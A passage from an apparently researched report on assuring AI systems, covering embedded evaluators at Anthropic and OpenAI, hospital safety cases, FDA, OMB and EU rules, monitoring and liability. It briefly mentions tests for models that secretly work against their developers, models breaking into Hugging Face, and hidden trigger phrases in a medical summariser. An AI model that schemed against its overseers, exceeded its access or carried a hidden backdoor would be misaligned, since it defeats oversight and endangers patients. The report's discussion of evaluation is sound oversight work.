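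Outsiders mostly get what developers choose to give them, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often have too little time, information and model access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but, they note, doesn't specify what that means in practice.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

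In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on 15 October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four participating organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
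|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
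| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, especially in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have offices and computers at Anthropic. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing what was redacted.

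These terms followed an argument about who would control the reports. Anonymous sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, a few weeks after their leaders had promised evaluators independence. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

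OpenAI can ask evaluators to remove confidential information and delay publication. In its September principles, it had already called for time to fix problems before reports came out, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable if criminals could use a report to exploit a flaw, but in the meantime customers keep using the model without knowing about the flaw.

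Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to request the removal of evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

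Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the pilot's limits. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version.

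Critics pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

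Evaluators also need time. METR staff and another researcher had six days at OpenAI to investigate the models' break-in at Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than people's.

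Redaction limited what readers can check in a METR study of Anthropic, which was separate from the embedded programme. The study found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, and argued that publishing the details would help other companies speed up too. He may be right, but readers have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

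A hospital should welcome these assessments, but they don't test its own system. They don't measure how often summaries omit allergies, and METR can't inspect Anthropic's customer data to find out what happens to patients' records. The assessments also only partly address the Pentagon's fear that a developer would work against its customer, because Apollo is looking for models that work against their developer.

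### How a safety case works

An organisation still has to combine this evidence and decide whether it is enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Britain required one for each offshore oil installation after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died.

In England, two NHS standards require safety cases for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Both organisations must keep a hazard log and appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer. Staff rate how severe and how likely each hazard is, then record what they have done to reduce the risk. A hospital can't simply adopt the manufacturer's safety case, because the manufacturer doesn't know how busy the hospital's clinics are or how its doctors will use the software.

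The hospital group might claim that one fixed version of its model is safe enough to summarise records for doctors who can open the full record beside the summary. It would break this claim into smaller ones. The test results below are invented:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries rarely omit an allergy | Staff checked 3,000 and found none missing | The rate could still be one in 1,000, or higher where notes are unusual |
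| Doctors catch most omissions | Staff planted 50 in test summaries and doctors caught 40 | The true share could be 66% to 90%, and may fall as doctors come to trust the tool |
| A summary uses only the right patient's record | A verified gate opens one record per session | Someone may have filed a letter under the wrong patient |
| A hidden function could do little damage | The model has no tools or network connection, and staff see plain text | A trigger phrase could still make it omit something |
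| The hospital is running the version it tested | The software's signed fingerprint matches | Someone may change the instructions or the records system |

The doubts combine. If N is the number of summaries a year, p the share that omit an allergy and c the share of omissions that doctors catch, the number that slip through is

N × p × (1 − c)

At the pessimistic end of both ranges, that is 10 million × 0.001 × 0.34, or 3,400 a year. Relying on doctors to skim the full records could be worse. If they miss one allergy in 200, they miss 50,000 a year. The safety officer would need a real measurement of the doctors' miss rate before approving the system.

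The table doesn't include the claim that the model has no hidden function. If a proposed use depends on that claim, the safety case will have a gap that more testing of summaries can't fill.

The AMLAS guidance (2021), by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York, sets out a method for building such arguments. It covers a machine learning component's development from defining its role, through safety requirements, data, training and checking, to deployment. Each stage produces both evidence and the part of the argument that relies on it. At the data stage, for instance, the team has to explain why its records represent the patients the system will be used for. The cost algorithm's developers might have found their mistake if they had been required to justify using spending as a measure of need.

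Festor, Jia and colleagues, including researchers at York, tried this approach in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). They studied an AI system that recommends fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, and defined four situations where certain treatments would be dangerous. In three of them, the system recommended the dangerous treatment less often than doctors had given it. In the fourth, there was no clear difference. The team then retrained the system with penalties for these choices, which made it safer without reducing its measured performance. The study used past records, so it doesn't show that patients would have done better.

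A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died, although contractors had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the contractors had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed a serious fire hazard. Someone paid to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The hospital should give an independent person the time and authority to challenge its argument and to stop the launch.

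### Explaining the institution to the doctor

A doctor in a busy clinic won't read a safety case, but she needs some reason to rely on the system. Theunissen and Browning want developers to provide background information, such as which patients a system suits. They call this an institutional explanation, and they think accuracy scores and heat maps mean little to doctors without it.

In one example, a patient's cancer had gone after gruelling chemotherapy. An AI system predicted that another round would make the cancer much less likely to return, and her doctors pressed her to go ahead. They couldn't tell her how developers had trained the system, which cancers it predicted best or when anyone had last evaluated it. She was also weighing how miserable the treatment had been. Basic facts about the system's testing would have helped her even if no one could explain the prediction.

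The explanation also has to change with circumstances. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an Epic algorithm to predict which patients would get worse, although no one had tested it independently for that purpose. Theunissen and Browning think this may have been defensible when doctors knew so little. Eight months later, the virus, patients and treatments had changed, so continuing without a new test was much harder to justify.

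Their argument is based on cases like these, not on a trial showing that doctors make better decisions with an institutional explanation. A supplier could also write a reassuring explanation for a bad product, so the hospital's safety officer should write it from the safety case and include the remaining doubts.

### American rules for health software

The closest US law comes to requiring understanding is an exemption that, since 2016, has excluded some software that supports medical decisions from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

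The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, methods, underlying data and validation results. The software should also identify the patient information it used and any that was missing. The new guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version towards software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option makes clinical sense and the other conditions hold.

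None of this requires a doctor to understand a model's weights. If a tool recommends an antibiotic and links to the relevant guideline and test result, a doctor can check the advice herself. She has nothing comparable to check when a model forecasts that a patient has a 31% chance of a stroke, so an opaque model that makes such forecasts would have difficulty qualifying.

Software that fails the test is regulated as a medical device. Its maker can still sell it after satisfying the FDA that it is safe and effective, often by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The law therefore lets makers avoid the FDA's demand for evidence by giving doctors a way to review the basis for the software's advice. That seems reasonable if doctors do review the advice, but busy doctors may not. The FDA's route doesn't guarantee strong evidence either, as the gaps in published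 device studies show.

From January 2025, a separate rule required developers of certified health-records software to give users a kind of label, often called a model card, for the predictive tools they supplied. It covered 31 kinds of information, including how the developer chose the training data, tested the tool elsewhere and checked it for fairness. This was close to an institutional explanation, and developers could provide it even for an opaque model. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider plan to cut regulation. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, even if the requirement is removed.

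### Rules for American agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which covers civilian agencies' use of AI. Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the people who use it, keep suitable human oversight and offer those affected a human review or appeal.

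The memorandum covers opaque and secret systems. An agency that can't get a system's code, model or data must test it another way, such as by sending it queries and studying the outputs. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. National security systems are exempt, so the memorandum would not have settled the Pentagon's argument with Anthropic.

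In December 2025, OMB went further and told agencies, in another memorandum (M-26-04), to obtain information such as model or system cards when they buy language models. But in the same month, the government proposed to stop requiring this kind of information from the makers of health-records software.

FedRAMP checks only whether a cloud service is secure enough for federal data, including how it handles access, encryption, logging and the response to attacks. Independent assessors examine the service, and the provider must keep reporting on its security. The assessors don't measure how often a language model is wrong or search its weights for hidden functions. Claude's FedRAMP approval was good evidence about the security of the computers it ran on, but it didn't show what Anthropic might have trained into the model, which was the Pentagon's question.

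### The EU's postponed requirements

The EU AI Act requires evidence about high-risk AI systems and some understanding of them. Providers will have to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documents and logs, and achieve suitable accuracy and security. Article 13 also requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its relevant abilities and limits, and to override it.

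These articles don't ban black boxes. A hospital could tell a doctor what a score means, how accurate it is for patients like hers and when to ignore it, without knowing how the model reached it. A regulator might decide that this isn't enough to "interpret" an individual score, and there has been no enforcement yet to show which reading will prevail.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would apply to the hospital group's summariser only if it counted as a medical device that needs outside certification.

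| Rule | What it requires | Does anyone have to understand the output? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption for decision support | Advice whose basis a professional can review | Yes, enough to check the advice |
| FDA device rules | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | No |
| Model cards for health software | Facts about training and testing | No |
| M-25-21 | Testing, monitoring, oversight and appeals | No |
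| FedRAMP | Security of the cloud service | No, and it doesn't test model behaviour |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | A hazard log and a safety case | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, accuracy, logs and oversight | Partly: deployers must be able to interpret it |

### Monitoring after launch

Hospitals used Epic's sepsis alert for years without recognising how many cases it missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so none of them can tell how the system performs across a hospital. Complaints have the same weakness, because a doctor who never learns about an allergy won't report that a summary left it out.

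The hospital group could check 200 randomly chosen summaries a week, which would take about seven hours, and investigate whenever it found two or more serious omissions. If the normal rate were one in 1,000, this rule would cause a false alarm about once a year. If an update raised the rate to one in 100, the group would get an alarm in less than two weeks on average. If the rate only doubled, to one in 500, it would take about 16 weeks. In either case, the group would have produced roughly 3,000 extra faulty summaries by then, so monitoring can't replace testing each update before release.

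Predictions are harder to monitor than summaries. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. A hospital may need to introduce the system in randomly chosen wards first, so that it can compare patients there with patients in the other wards.

Rules increasingly require monitoring while a system is in use. Under DCB0160, the hospital must maintain its hazard log for as long as it uses the software. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them and report serious incidents, and deployers to keep logs for at least six months. The FDA can approve in advance a manufacturer's plan for changing and retesting an AI device, so that each planned update doesn't need a new application.

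### Who is liable

Suppose an AI summary of a patient's record omits a penicillin allergy, a doctor prescribes the drug and the patient dies. The family could sue the doctor for not checking the record, the hospital for its staff's mistake or for introducing the system carelessly, and the supplier for a defective product. Courts have decided few such cases involving AI, so it is uncertain how they would divide blame. An explanation of the model's output may matter less than whether the doctor had time to open the record and whether the hospital knew about earlier omissions.

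In the United States, a malpractice claim usually depends on whether the doctor acted as a competent colleague would have. Claims against a software supplier are harder to predict, partly because courts have often treated software as a service, to which strict product liability doesn't apply. The contract may also limit the supplier's liability to the hospital, which would leave the hospital with much of the risk of a model it can't inspect.

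A new EU Product Liability Directive will soon make claims against suppliers easier. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Injured people don't have to prove that the company was careless, but they normally have to prove that the product was defective and caused their harm. If technical complexity makes that excessively difficult, and they can show that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the company proves otherwise.

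This rule could make opacity expensive for suppliers. A family wouldn't have to explain why the model left out the allergy, and a supplier that couldn't explain it either would have to defend itself with test results, logs and records of what the hospital did with the software. The directive covers injury and death but not the disclosure of a diagnosis to the wrong person. In that case the patient would rely mainly on privacy law, under which the hospital is usually still responsible for the data even if its supplier caused the leak.
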